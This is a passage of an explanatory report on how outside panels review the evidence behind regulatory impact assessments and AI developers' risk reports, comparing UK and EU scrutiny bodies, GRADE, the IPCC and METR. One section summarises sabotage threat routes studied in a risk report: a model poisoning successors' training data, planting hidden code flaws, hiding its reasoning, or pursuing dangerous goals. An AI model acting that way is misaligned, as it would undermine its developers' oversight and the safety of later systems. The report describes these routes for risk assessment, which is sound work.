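# External review of the evidence behind AI risk assessments and safety evaluations

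## What an external review of evidence examines

In an external review of evidence, people outside the body that wrote an assessment examine whether its data and reasoning support its conclusion. They do not judge whether the policy or product is a good idea. For example, reviewers who think a proposed rule is sensible may still find that the department behind it has not shown what the rule will cost.

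Governments use external review for new regulation. A department that proposes a rule writes an impact assessment, which estimates the rule's costs and benefits and considers alternatives, and a standing panel rates the assessment before ministers act on it. The UK Regulatory Policy Committee, which dates from 2009 according to City AM's *Business groups warn against axing ‘fundamental’ red tape watchdog*, rates the evidence and analysis behind British regulatory proposals. The European Commission describes the EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board as an independent body within the Commission that checks the quality of its draft impact assessments. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an American nonprofit that tests AI models and, since 2025, has also reviewed risk assessments that the AI developer Anthropic writes about its own models.

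### From measurement to decision

In an AI risk assessment or safety evaluation, someone measures something, infers from the measurement what is true in cases nobody measured, and states the result as a claim. Then someone, often a different person, makes a decision based on that claim.

In an invented example, a county engineer has to find out whether an old road bridge can carry ordinary traffic, including 40-tonne lorries. He sends one 5-tonne lorry across, sees no cracks or sagging, and writes that the bridge is safe, so the county opens it.

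The engineer accurately recorded that the lorry crossed the bridge. The problem is the inference from one light lorry to all traffic, and this is where a reviewer does most of her work. She also asks whether the engineer measured the right thing, and whether the claim is broader than any inference from that test could support. She does not judge whether the county should open the bridge, since it may have reasons that the engineer's report doesn't cover, for instance that the only other road to the hospital takes an hour.

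Now suppose the bridge really can carry 40 tonnes. The engineer's conclusion is true, but his evidence for it is still inadequate, because a bridge that collapses at 20 tonnes would also have held up the light lorry. Say that, judging by its age and type, the bridge had an 80% chance of being strong enough before the test. If strong and weak bridges both pass the light-lorry test every time, the chance afterwards is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), which is still 80%. If the engineer had used a 40-tonne lorry, which a strong bridge always survives and a weak one survives one time in ten, a pass would have raised the chance to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.02), or about 98%.

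An adverse review means that the reviewers found the evidence inadequate to support the conclusion, not that they expect the bridge to fall. The county in the example has been lucky, but if its engineer keeps testing bridges this way, he will eventually pass a weak one.

A reader of any review needs to know both whether the document makes its case and whether the reviewer believes the conclusion, because the answers can differ. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and cited a survey about use of the model. METR (2026) thought that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer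 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the two answers in separate columns.

### Four activities that people confuse

After one engineer has reported on a bridge, a second could drive a heavier lorry over it or check whether the reasoning in the report holds. She could also check that the first engineer had a valid licence and inspected the bridge by the legal deadline, or she could tell the county whether to open the road. People call all of these "review" or "oversight", but a favourable result means something different in each case.

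Running new tests and reviewing someone else's evidence are the activities most easily confused, because the same organisations do both. OpenAI lists them separately when describing its work with outside partners. In independent evaluations, the partners run tests in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, and in methodology reviews, they examine how OpenAI evaluates and interprets risk. A new test adds a measurement but does not settle whether all of the developer's measurements, taken together, support its conclusions. A reviewer who sees only the developer's argument can miss that the developer ran a test badly.

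In practice, reviewers also use test results. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report, it used its own earlier estimates of how long a task Anthropic's models could complete, which it had not made for the review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR carried out its own risk assessment, with the participation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, rather than reviewing one that a company had written.

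Auditing compliance means checking conduct against a rule or a company's own policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to having a third party check about once a year whether it kept to its main procedural commitments. The check excludes "substantive outcomes". Anthropic could therefore pass by publishing every report on schedule, disclosing every redaction and giving every briefing it promised, even if its arguments about risk were weak.

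Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee likewise looks at both compliance and evidence. Government departments there are required to carry out post-implementation reviews, which look back at whether a regulation worked. In *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, Gibson (2026), who chairs the committee, counted 40 overdue reviews, down from 47 in May. The committee also rates whether a finished review gives enough evidence for its recommendations, so a department can complete a review on time and still fail on evidence.

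Judging a decision is the job of whoever is accountable for it. The EU board gives opinions on impact assessments, but the College of Commissioners decides on the initiatives. The Regulatory Policy Committee commits in *RPC opinions and ratings explained* (2025) not to comment on the merits of a policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decisions on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what the company deploys. Such decisions involve weighing benefits against harms, which people can do differently even when they agree on the evidence.

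The line between evidence and decision is not always clear. Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to cover the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis, any disagreement with key claims, and recommendations for reducing risk. The recommendations are advice about what to do. In Brussels, a proposal normally needs a favourable opinion from the board before it can go forward, so the board's judgement of the evidence can hold up the policy.

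In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" to mean more than a compliance check. Their auditors would have deep access to non-public information, and would both verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations operating them. An assessment involves either or both. By these definitions, a review of evidence is an assessment but need not be an audit. Anyone commissioning outside scrutiny would do well to specify in the contract which of these activities it covers, because the public will probably not know the difference when the company announces the result.

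### What an AI developer's risk report is

A risk assessment is a reasoned estimate of how likely and how severe specified harms are. A risk report is an AI developer's written argument about the risk that its own models pose. The argument rests partly on safety evaluations, which are tests or experiments that measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing.

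In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues asked how likely it was that Claude Opus 4, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. They described the risk as they saw it, and avoided the more familiar term "safety case" because it might imply that they had reduced the risk to a level fixed beforehand.

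The argument rested on three general claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of work without human help. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of its actions on complex tasks. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. Bowman and colleagues then examined nine specific routes to disaster, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data or planting hidden flaws in code, and argued that each was improbable.

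Different kinds of test feed different parts of such an argument:

- Capability evaluations set the model tasks and record how well it does. They bear on whether it could carry out a complicated plan at all.
- Alignment evaluations look at what the model tends to do, for example when a situation gives it an opening to deceive or to disobey.
- Safeguard tests measure whether monitoring, filters or access controls stop harmful behaviour or catch it.

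Some of the evidence does not come from testing the model itself. In the pilot, Anthropic also relied on how its deployed models had behaved in use, on their similarity to earlier generations, and on trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so they can study the flaw or find out whether their methods detect it.

None of these tests measures the risk of catastrophe directly. A capability score records how the model performed on particular tasks on particular days, but the assessment's conclusion covers everything the model might do when anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff. Getting from the score to the conclusion takes a long inference, probably longer than in most impact assessments, where the analyst can often look up what a similar rule cost in the past. This is the main reason checking the scores alone is not enough.

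Anthropic has since made risk reports a regular commitment. The version of its policy that took effect in July 2026 requires one every three to six months. Each report must set out the threats considered, the evidence about each model, the protections in place and an overall estimate of risk, and explain whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's own specialists draft the risk report, for decent reasons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they developed them, and an outsider starting from nothing could hardly write the first draft. But the company also gains from finding that the risk is low, because it can then release its model, sell it and keep pace with competitors, whereas a high-risk finding means delay and expense. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict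 of interest, and they mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early so that a launch stays on schedule.

This matters even if nobody lies. Brundage and colleagues also cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. Publishing the reasoning helps because others can then argue with it, but *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the governance institute GovAI, still described the new reports as resting largely on self-reporting. A government department is in a similar position when it writes the impact assessment for a rule it wants. When ministers were considering the future of the Regulatory Policy Committee, business groups whose letter City AM covered feared that departments would end up judging their own work.

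### What a review can change

An external review can affect the document under review, the decision at hand, or later practice. Suppose the second engineer tells the county that the light-lorry test is inadequate. The first engineer may revise his report, either by running a heavier test or by claiming only that the bridge is safe for vehicles under 5 tonnes. The county may keep the bridge shut, or it may open the bridge as planned but test every other bridge with heavy lorries from then on. Any of these effects can occur without the others, so a claim that reviews "work" is unclear unless the speaker specifies which effect they mean.

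Effects on the document are the easiest to observe. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) reports that it initially finds more than 30% of impact assessments unfit for purpose, and that after its feedback the share falls below 5% in the final versions. These figures are the committee's own, measured against its own standard. They are good evidence that the assessments improve, but they don't show whether any rule changed as a result. METR's first review of Anthropic shows a similar pattern on a small scale. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the difference between the totals is not the number of issues fixed.

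A review affects the decision if ministers drop or amend a rule, or a company holds back a model, because of what the reviewers found. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Recommendations used when scrutinising impact assessments*, guidance last updated in 2014, describes how this could happen in Britain. The committee gives ministers an opinion on the analysis, and the opinion informs their choice of whether to proceed. It is harder to show that an opinion affected a particular decision, because ministers who go ahead after a favourable opinion might have gone ahead without one, and those who drop a proposal may have had other reasons.

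Later practice covers what an organisation does differently the next time, in its tests, training methods or record-keeping. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the pilot report and working with its internal and external reviewers led them to revise their threat models substantially. They say this work also "supported" changes in how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make the models' written reasoning reflect more faithfully what they are doing. This is a company's account of its own conduct, and it does not distinguish METR's contribution from that of Anthropic's internal reviewers or from what the authors noticed themselves while writing.

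## How expert panels rate evidence

Scrutiny panels, the standing panels that rate impact assessments, usually give their verdict as one word or colour, which anyone can quote without reading the full opinion. But the same word can mean quite different things, depending on which parts of the assessment the panel rated and how many attempts the department had. Britain and the EU have made different choices here. Medicine and climate science use scales that rate how sure people should be of a claim, rather than how well one document argues for it.

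### The UK committee: green or red

The Regulatory Policy Committee may see a British regulation at three points. The responsible department submits an options assessment while it is choosing between ways of tackling a problem. When the proposal is nearly final, and if its effects are significant, the department submits an impact assessment with fuller estimates of the costs and benefits and who they fall on. Some years after the regulation takes effect, the department submits a post-implementation review.

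The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Scrutiny of Government Impact Assessments* (2021) describes how the committee reviews a final-stage impact assessment submitted by a department. If the committee finds faults that would earn a red rating, it usually first sends an initial review notice, which lists the faults and lets the department revise and resubmit. The committee then rates the new version green (fit for purpose) or red (not fit for purpose) and publishes an opinion for Parliament to use, but a red rating does not veto the proposal.

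In 2021 the committee sent notices on nine of 53 final-stage assessments, and seven of the nine received a green rating after revision. A reader can't tell from the rating alone whether an assessment passed the first time or only after revision.

This was the procedure under an older version of the Better Regulation Framework, the government's rules for making regulations, which changed in September 2023. The committee still reports separate figures for first submissions and final versions, so the notice, or something like it, still seems to be in use.

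Under the present framework, the committee gives formal ratings to three areas of an options assessment or impact assessment:

- **Rationale.** The department has to explain the problem and show why the government needs to step in.
- **Identification of options.** It has to consider a range of alternatives, and include an assessment of the effect on small businesses (fewer than 50 employees) and micro businesses (fewer than 10).
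- **Justification for the preferred way forward.** It has to give evidence for the option it recommends.

An assessment can get a red rating if one of its three areas is insufficient, however good the other two are. The Regulatory Policy Committee treated this as a firm rule in its 2025 guidance, but wrote in April 2026 that such an assessment is "likely" to get a red (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2026). The softer wording leaves room for judgement in borderline cases, though a department with one weak area could reasonably be unsure which version applies to it.

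The committee says a vague rationale is one of the most common reasons for a red rating. Departments also tend to overlook doing nothing or solving the problem without regulation, and they often neglect small firms. The committee expects departments to exempt small firms by default or give evidence for not doing so.

The committee also uses a four-level scale of good, satisfactory, weak and very weak. This scale is older than the present framework, but the committee still applies it to two areas that it does not formally rate, the regulatory scorecard (a standard summary of the expected effects) and the plan for monitoring and evaluating the regulation. Only a good or satisfactory analysis gives enough support for a decision.

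A weak scorecard alone doesn't turn an assessment red, though the committee will work with a department that keeps getting low marks in the same area. The committee says a green assessment gives adequate support for a decision by ministers or Parliament. Oddly, it can still give a green to an assessment whose scorecard, in its own view, does not give that support.

Before September 2023, a final-stage assessment could get a red for its estimate of the direct cost to business or for its treatment of small firms, according to a Regulatory Policy Committee note on the old framework. At that stage, the committee marked rationale and options only on the four-level scale. A department that costed its rule carefully but never seriously considered an alternative could therefore have got a green then but could get a red now. This means that comparing the share of greens before and after September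 2023 can't show whether departments have improved.

### The EU board: positive, with reservations, or negative

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board has nine full-time members: five senior European Commission officials, including the chair, and four outside experts. They judge drafts against the Commission's guidelines for good lawmaking. According to a note on the website of the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, members are chosen for their analytical skills and their knowledge of these guidelines, and the Board is not designed to have deep knowledge of any policy field. Its members are better placed to notice that a cost estimate has no source than that a technical claim about AI is wrong.

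The procedure begins when the department in charge of a proposal submits a draft impact assessment. The Board issues a quality checklist, and Ferris, in *The Role of the EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, reports that in 2022 departments could answer it in writing before the meeting, which helped the discussion. The guidelines are public but the checklist is not, as Danciu, Martens and Marneffe (2024), in *Assessing the quality of European Impact Assessments*, point out, so outsiders can't know exactly what the Board looks for. After the meeting the Board gives one of three opinions, which the European Commission still lists as the current categories:

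- **Positive.** The proposal can go forward, though the Board may still ask for improvements.
- **Positive with reservations.** The proposal can also go forward. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is an example.
- **Negative.** The department must revise the draft and resubmit it for a second opinion.

The same ratings have a different effect when the Board examines an evaluation, which looks back at how an existing law has worked. A department can publish an evaluation despite a negative opinion, and it can choose whether to ask for a second opinion.

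If the Board gives an impact assessment a second negative opinion, only the Vice-President for Inter-institutional Relations and Foresight may put the proposal to the College of Commissioners, according to the Commission's page. The College, which is the Commission's political leadership, then decides whether to go ahead. The page is probably out of date on who holds this power. Ferris gave the same title in 2023, but it belonged to a member of the Commission that left office in 2024. Second negative opinions are rare, and Ferris lists no more than four in any year from 2016 to 2022.

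The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) contains three opinions on a proposal to expand computing capacity in Europe and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers. In January 2026 the Board gave a negative opinion, finding that the department behind the proposal had not established why European providers were losing market share and that its benefit-cost ratios were not plausible.

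The department resubmitted in February and received another negative opinion. This time the Board objected that some assumptions, such as how much market share European firms would gain, seemed to drive the results, even though the department admitted choosing them arbitrarily. The Board called its opinion "as a rule, final" and added that the department could seek political guidance on whether, and on what conditions, to proceed. The department submitted a third draft on 30 April, and the Board gave it a positive opinion.

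A second negative opinion can therefore lead to a third attempt as well as to a political override. The Board didn't record in its third opinion who had allowed the third attempt or on what terms.

### How medicine and climate science grade evidence

The two panels rate documents, so a department's assessment can deserve a red if it leaves out an excellent study, even one that proves the assessment right. Scientific bodies that grade evidence usually rate how much confidence a claim deserves given all the relevant research, whoever did it and wherever they published it.

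The World Health Organization and many groups that write medical guidelines rate evidence with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers consider together all the studies of one outcome, such as a drug's effect on deaths within a year, and assign that evidence one of four levels of certainty. High certainty means they are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate certainty means they think it is probably close but could be substantially different. Low certainty means they have limited confidence in the estimate, and very low certainty means they think the true effect is likely to be substantially different from it.

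Evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which patients or their doctors choose, normally starts at low, because people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that nobody recorded. Reviewers then look for five reasons to move the evidence down, by one level or sometimes two:

- **Risk of bias.** The researchers ran the studies in a way that could distort the results, for instance by letting patients know who was getting the real drug.
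- **Inconsistency.** The studies give different answers and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness.** The studies cover different people, treatments or outcomes from those in question.
- **Imprecision.** The studies include too few patients or events to narrow down the size of the effect.
- **Publication bias.** Other studies with disappointing results probably exist, but nobody published them.

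Reviewers can also move evidence up, and they mostly do this for observational studies. They can do so if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely distortions would have hidden the effect rather than produced it. Suppose doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still survived more often than the others. The difference in sickness can't explain the result, because it should have made the drug look worse.

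If five small randomised trials find that a new painkiller works, the evidence starts with a rating of high. If patients could tell which pill they had, reviewers lower the rating one level for risk of bias. If the results are also compatible with anything from a large benefit to none, they lower it another level for imprecision, to low. The research linking smoking to lung cancer is observational, so it starts at low. Its rating can rise to high without any randomised trials because smokers get the disease many times as often as non-smokers, and heavy smokers get it more often than light ones.

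The reasons for a rating are at least as useful as the level, because they show what would fix the problem. In GRADE's terms, the engineer who tested the county bridge with one light lorry had indirect evidence. If he mistook it for imprecise evidence, he might send the same lorry across another hundred times and learn nothing about heavier traffic.

GRADE has limits too. A low rating means the estimate is unreliable, but people often misread it as a finding that the treatment doesn't work. The levels are not probabilities, and reviewers can disagree about whether a fault should lower the rating by one level, two or none. The system works best when several studies address roughly the same question, whereas an AI developer may have one experiment on one model, and may have a new model before anyone can repeat the experiment.

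GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, which is either strong or weak. When deciding the strength, guideline authors also consider side effects, cost and what patients value. They may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the patient would otherwise probably die.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, bases its confidence scale on separate judgements of evidence and agreement. Under guidance the IPCC issued in 2010, its authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high.

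Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but the guidance contains no formula for combining them. Robust evidence with high agreement puts a finding near the top of the scale, and limited evidence with low agreement puts it near the bottom. Authors have to use their judgement for findings in between.

The IPCC expresses probability on a separate scale from confidence. "Likely", for example, means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Two people can give the same probability with different levels of confidence. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and got heads about half the time can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about two horses might also give each a 50% chance of beating the other, but with very low confidence.

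The IPCC's sixth assessment gives both a likelihood and a confidence level for one finding. It estimates that doubling carbon dioxide would cause long-run warming of 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius, and it rates this range "likely" with high confidence. "Likely" means at least a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies in the range, and "high confidence" means the panel judged that it had good grounds for saying so.

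Combining ratings of evidence and agreement into a single confidence level loses some information. Medium confidence could mean that experts agree about the little evidence they have, or that they have plenty of evidence but disagree about it. More research might help in the first case and a good argument in the second, so readers need to see both ratings as well as the final level.

Agreement can also mislead. If five experts trust the same faulty measurement, they will agree, but their agreement rests on only one piece of evidence. This is a particular danger when experts review an AI developer's risk report, because most of them will be looking at tests the developer ran itself.

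| Scale | What it rates | Levels | What the level alone cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK formal rating | An assessment's rationale, options and justification | Green, red | How narrowly it passed or failed |
| UK quality indicators | Other parts of an assessment | Good, satisfactory, weak, very weak | Whether the assessment passed |
| EU opinion | A whole draft assessment | Positive, positive with reservations, negative | Which parts are weak |
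| GRADE | The evidence about one outcome | High, moderate, low, very low | How large the effect is, or what to do about it |
| IPCC confidence | One finding | Very low to very high | How probable the finding is |

### One verdict or several

A panel can give an assessment one overall verdict or rate each claim separately. An overall verdict is convenient for ministers, who have one decision to make about a proposal, and it makes it harder for a department to quote only its best ratings. If a proposal needs a pass to go forward, someone has to set the standard for passing.

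An assessment can receive a good overall verdict even when parts of it are weak. In the British figures for 2021, the committee rated at least one part weak or very weak in 43% of final-stage assessments, or about 23 of the 53. All but two of the 53 seem to have ended with a green rating. If so, at least 20 or so passed despite having a part that the committee thought was not good enough.

Separate ratings show where the weaknesses are, but the reader still has to combine them, and how to do that depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose a developer makes three claims about its model, and a reviewer thinks each has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. If the model is safe only when all three are true, the chance that it is safe is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If any one of them is enough, the same ratings give a chance of 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 99.9%.

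The second calculation, which the developer might prefer, is sometimes right, but the 99.9% holds only if the claims are independent. If all three rest on the same test and that test is broken, they may all lose their support at once.

A reviewer who rates claims separately should therefore also say which ones would change the conclusion if they failed. A weak rating for a minor claim may not matter much, but averaging the ratings would be a mistake, because ten well-supported details can't make up for one unsupported claim that the conclusion depends on. The UK committee avoids averaging, since one bad area is enough for an assessment to fail. Similarly, under GRADE, the overall rating of the evidence behind a recommendation is normally the lowest rating among the outcomes that are critical to the decision.

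METR rates the evidence in AI risk reports on its own scale and, unlike either panel, also gives its view of the conclusion.

### The two opinions on the AI Act

In 2020 the European Commission was preparing the AI Act, a law that would ban some uses of AI and set requirements for others that it considered high-risk. The department in charge submitted its draft impact assessment to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board on 18 November, and the Board discussed it on 16 December. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021) contains both of the Board's opinions.

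The Board's first opinion was negative, for three main reasons. One was that the department had not made clear how the law would fit with other planned initiatives, especially new rules on liability, which decide who pays when an AI system causes harm. If victims can easily sue, companies already have a reason to be careful, and there may be less need for the law's detailed requirements in advance. The Board asked the department to justify how it had divided the work between the law and the liability rules.

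The Board also found the policy options underdeveloped. The department had concentrated on the legal form of each option and said too little about what the law would require. It had left some options out and discarded others without explaining why. The Board asked why the department had chosen the four practices that the law would ban, and what justified its definition and list of high-risk systems. It also asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks when the department itself described AI systems as complex, unpredictable and constantly changing. This was probably the sharpest question in the opinion, because the department was relying on regulators to identify those risks.

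The third reason was that the Board could not tell how large the costs would be for the kinds of AI that the law covered, or whether they would keep small firms out of the market. Many of these costs were fixed, so a company would pay about the same for a product whether it sold ten copies or ten million. A start-up with one product and few customers may not be able to afford costs that a large company can easily absorb.

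In the rest of its opinion, the Board made many more requests, including an estimate of the risk that companies would develop high-risk AI outside Europe, lessons from the United States, China and South Korea, and a fairer account of what different groups had said in the consultation. It also asked the department to explain what success would look like and how to measure it. The Board did not write anywhere in the opinion that regulating AI was a bad idea.

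The department resubmitted its assessment on 23 February 2021, ten weeks after the meeting. The Board reviewed the new version in writing and gave a positive second opinion, with a cover page dated 22 March. It noted substantial changes and significant improvements, particularly to the links with other initiatives and the content of the options.

The final text is the European Commission's *Impact Assessment*, dated 21 April 2021. The Commission does not usually publish drafts, so the best available check is to compare the Board's complaints with the final version.

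| Main fault, December 2020 | Final assessment, April 2021 | Board's second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear links with other initiatives, especially on liability | A timetable for three linked initiatives, and a discussion of how they fit together | Clearer |
| Options incomplete and short on content | Five options, from a voluntary label to requirements for all AI, and a section on discarded options | Clearer |
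| Unclear costs, with a possible barrier to small firms | Sections on costs and on small firms | No clear justification or sources for the costs |

The Board still objected to the cost figures. The department had not justified them or given their sources, and some differed from those in the study it had commissioned to support the assessment. The Board wrote that the remaining uncertainty made it difficult to judge whether fixed costs could shut out small firms or newcomers. It had made nearly the same complaint in December as one of three reasons for a negative opinion, but in March it gave a positive opinion and included the complaint as a recommendation.

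The figures are in a table at the end of the second opinion. The department estimated that a company would pay €6,000 to €7,000 per AI application to meet the requirements, another €3,000 to €7,500 to have someone verify this, and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs. It also listed four benefits, such as fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights and greater trust in AI, but marked each of them as "not quantifiable" or "not directly quantifiable".

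The Board gave the assessment a positive opinion even though it could not trace the costs and nobody had measured the benefits. Someone who heard only that the Board had approved the evidence would probably assume it was stronger. This doesn't make the law a mistake, since some important benefits are hard to put a price on.

The result might have been different under the UK committee's rule, because that committee counts the assessment of small businesses as part of the options and usually gives a red rating if one area is insufficient. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board could also have chosen its middle category, positive with reservations, as it did in its second opinion on the Data Act, *Impact assessment / Data Act* (2022). The Board didn't explain in its AI Act opinion why the doubts about costs did not count as a reservation.

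The Board did not go back through its December list, so it is also hard to tell what became of its other requests. Its silence on how to identify high risks could mean that the department had answered the question well, or only that the assessment as a whole was now good enough. Separate ratings for each of the original faults would have settled this in perhaps half a page.

The Board told the department to address the remaining recommendation before consulting the rest of the Commission, but it did not ask to see the assessment again. The Commission adopted its proposal on 21 April 2021. Ferris explains that the Board's opinions become public only after adoption, to protect frank discussion inside the Commission. Outsiders could therefore read that the first draft had failed only when the proposal was already on its way to Parliament and the member states.

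## Whether a panel's rating changes the decision

Departments rewrite their assessments when a panel rejects them. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Revision of the Better Regulation Framework* (2024) reports figures for the previous year that Stephen Gibson, who chairs the UK committee, gave the House of Lords in January 2024. Gibson's committee examined 49 final-stage assessments and sent back 20 (41%). It eventually rated three red (6%) and the other 46 green. If all three reds were among the 20 sent back, then 17 of those 20 (85%) passed after revision.

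The true share could be higher, because some of the red-rated assessments may never have had a second attempt. Departments ask for a faster review in about 40% of cases. A resubmission takes another 10 to 15 days, and a faster review often leaves no time for one, so a poor assessment is rated red on the first attempt.

Even the number of red ratings is uncertain. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Red rated RPC opinions (since May 2015)* has five entries dated 2023, while Gibson counts three. One entry, on crypto investments, concerned a cost estimate rather than a full assessment. The remaining difference may come from counting by publication date.

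### Revised drafts improve, but first drafts have got worse

If departments learned from these rejections, fewer first drafts should fail as the years go by. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) covers 174 assessments since 2020. In the first two years of the data, the share of first submissions that the committee rejected rose from 18% to 40%. It has since fallen to 29%, which is still well above where it started. The quality ratings mostly fell too:

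| Area | Good or satisfactory before April 2022 | Good or satisfactory since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale and options | 84% | 71% |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 90% | 76% |
| Wider impacts | 75% | 59% |
| Monitoring and evaluation plans | 63% | 71% |

The Regulatory Policy Committee's final ratings had worsened by early 2023. Its *Government impact assessments increasingly poor quality and too late* (2023) reports that the committee had published red opinions on eight measures since 2021, after none between 2016 and 2020.

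The committee may still have a lasting effect. Departments were dealing with the pandemic and Brexit for part of the period, and the committee may have become stricter. The chance to resubmit may also make first drafts worse, since a busy department can send in a rough version and let the committee find the faults. The Regulatory Policy Committee rightly asks how good the analysis would be without its scrutiny, but nobody has a comparable set of British assessments that were not scrutinised.

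The committee has also tried publishing the number of overdue post-implementation reviews by department, with mixed results. In May 2026 it challenged the energy department to clear its backlog, and the department did so by November. The housing ministry promised to clear its backlog by November but still had six reviews outstanding, the same number as in May, Gibson reports. The Food Standards Agency also had six in May and made no progress.

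In *Meet the critics*, Senninger and Blom‐Hansen (2021) studied 673 opinions of the EU Board and compared almost 100 draft proposals with the final versions. They used machine learning and quantitative text analysis, in which a computer classifies and compares wording. They concluded that the Board is an active watchdog and that the Commission's departments take it seriously. Danciu and colleagues report the study's main figures, which show that the Board asked for five major changes on average and rejected 39% of assessments at the first opinion and 7% at the second.

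The European Commission counts nine second rejections among the 314 impact assessments that the Board examined from 2016 to 2021, or just under 3%. The 7% figure is probably a share of second opinions rather than of all assessments. If 39% of assessments fail once and 7% of those fail again, 2.7% (0.39 × 0.07) fail twice, which is close to the Commission's figure.

Comparing texts can show that departments changed their text, and perhaps that they changed the parts the Board had complained about, but not that the new text is more accurate. Some of the changes would have happened without the Board, because officials keep editing a proposal until the Commission adopts it.

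### Why passing on the second attempt doesn't show a better decision

Suppose a department proposes a rule requiring every restaurant to install a new kind of smoke alarm. Its first assessment has no estimate of the cost to small restaurants, so the panel rejects it. The department commissions a survey, finds that the alarm costs £900 per restaurant, and adds the figure and its source to the assessment. The panel passes the second version, but the wording of the rule has not changed.

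The minister may now be better informed, but the panel's statistics don't show whether the review could have changed her decision. Perhaps she would have dropped the rule if the figure had been £9,000, in which case the review was useful even though it changed nothing this time. Or perhaps she had promised the alarms in a speech and would have gone ahead whatever the figure.

Resubmissions are also likely to pass because the department has a list of the faults, and the same panel checks whether it has dealt with them. Similarly, a student who resits an exam after seeing the examiner's comments will usually do better, whether or not he understands the subject better.

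The pass rate can also miss a panel's largest effects. If a department abandons a proposal after a damning first opinion, it never resubmits, so the proposal doesn't count as a success for the panel. A department may also drop a weak idea earlier because it expects harsh criticism from the panel. To measure these effects, a researcher would need a record of the proposals that departments dropped, which few departments would readily provide.

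### What happened to measures with a red rating

The UK committee's list of red opinions has 18 entries, from October 2015 to April 2025. Three of the best-known bills on the list became law.

The Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Bill let ministers require a basic level of service during strikes in sectors such as rail and health. The department submitted its assessment late, and the committee published its red opinion in February 2023, after the House of Commons had passed the bill. It became law that July.

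The Employment Rights Bill, from the Labour government that took office in 2024, strengthened the rights of workers and trade unions. The committee rated the bill's assessment red in November 2024. Opposition politicians can quote a red rating in their criticism, as Griffith, the Conservative shadow business secretary, does in *‘What do they have to hide?’*. He quotes the committee's complaints of weak evidence, poor appraisal of the options and too little analysis of employers' costs. Parliament still passed the bill, which also repealed the strikes law, in December 2025.

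The third bill, on retained EU law, did change. The first draft would have cancelled thousands of laws inherited from the EU at the end of 2023, except for those that ministers chose to keep. The committee rated the assessment red in November 2022. In May 2023 the government replaced the automatic cancellation with a list of about 600 laws to be cancelled, and the bill passed in June. The red rating may have contributed, but outsiders can't tell how much, because business groups, unions, environmental charities and members of the House of Lords had also objected, and officials were struggling to work through so many laws in time.

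These cases show that governments of both main parties will go ahead with an important bill despite a red rating. We can't tell from them how often a red rating stops a measure. The committee describes the list as covering instances in which departments chose to proceed without a fit-for-purpose assessment, so a measure dropped after a red rating would probably not be on it.

The European Commission adopted every initiative whose impact assessment had received a second negative opinion in 2021 or 2022. It says that in these cases it explained publicly why it was proceeding and made sure the evidence was enough for the scope of the proposal, which suggests that some proposals became narrower. So a second negative opinion may still affect what is in a proposal, even if it rarely stops one.

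### American attempts to measure the effect

A few bills chosen for their fame are a poor sample, so researchers in the United States have tried scoring many analyses at once. Federal agencies there must write a regulatory impact analysis for major rules, and a White House office reviews it.

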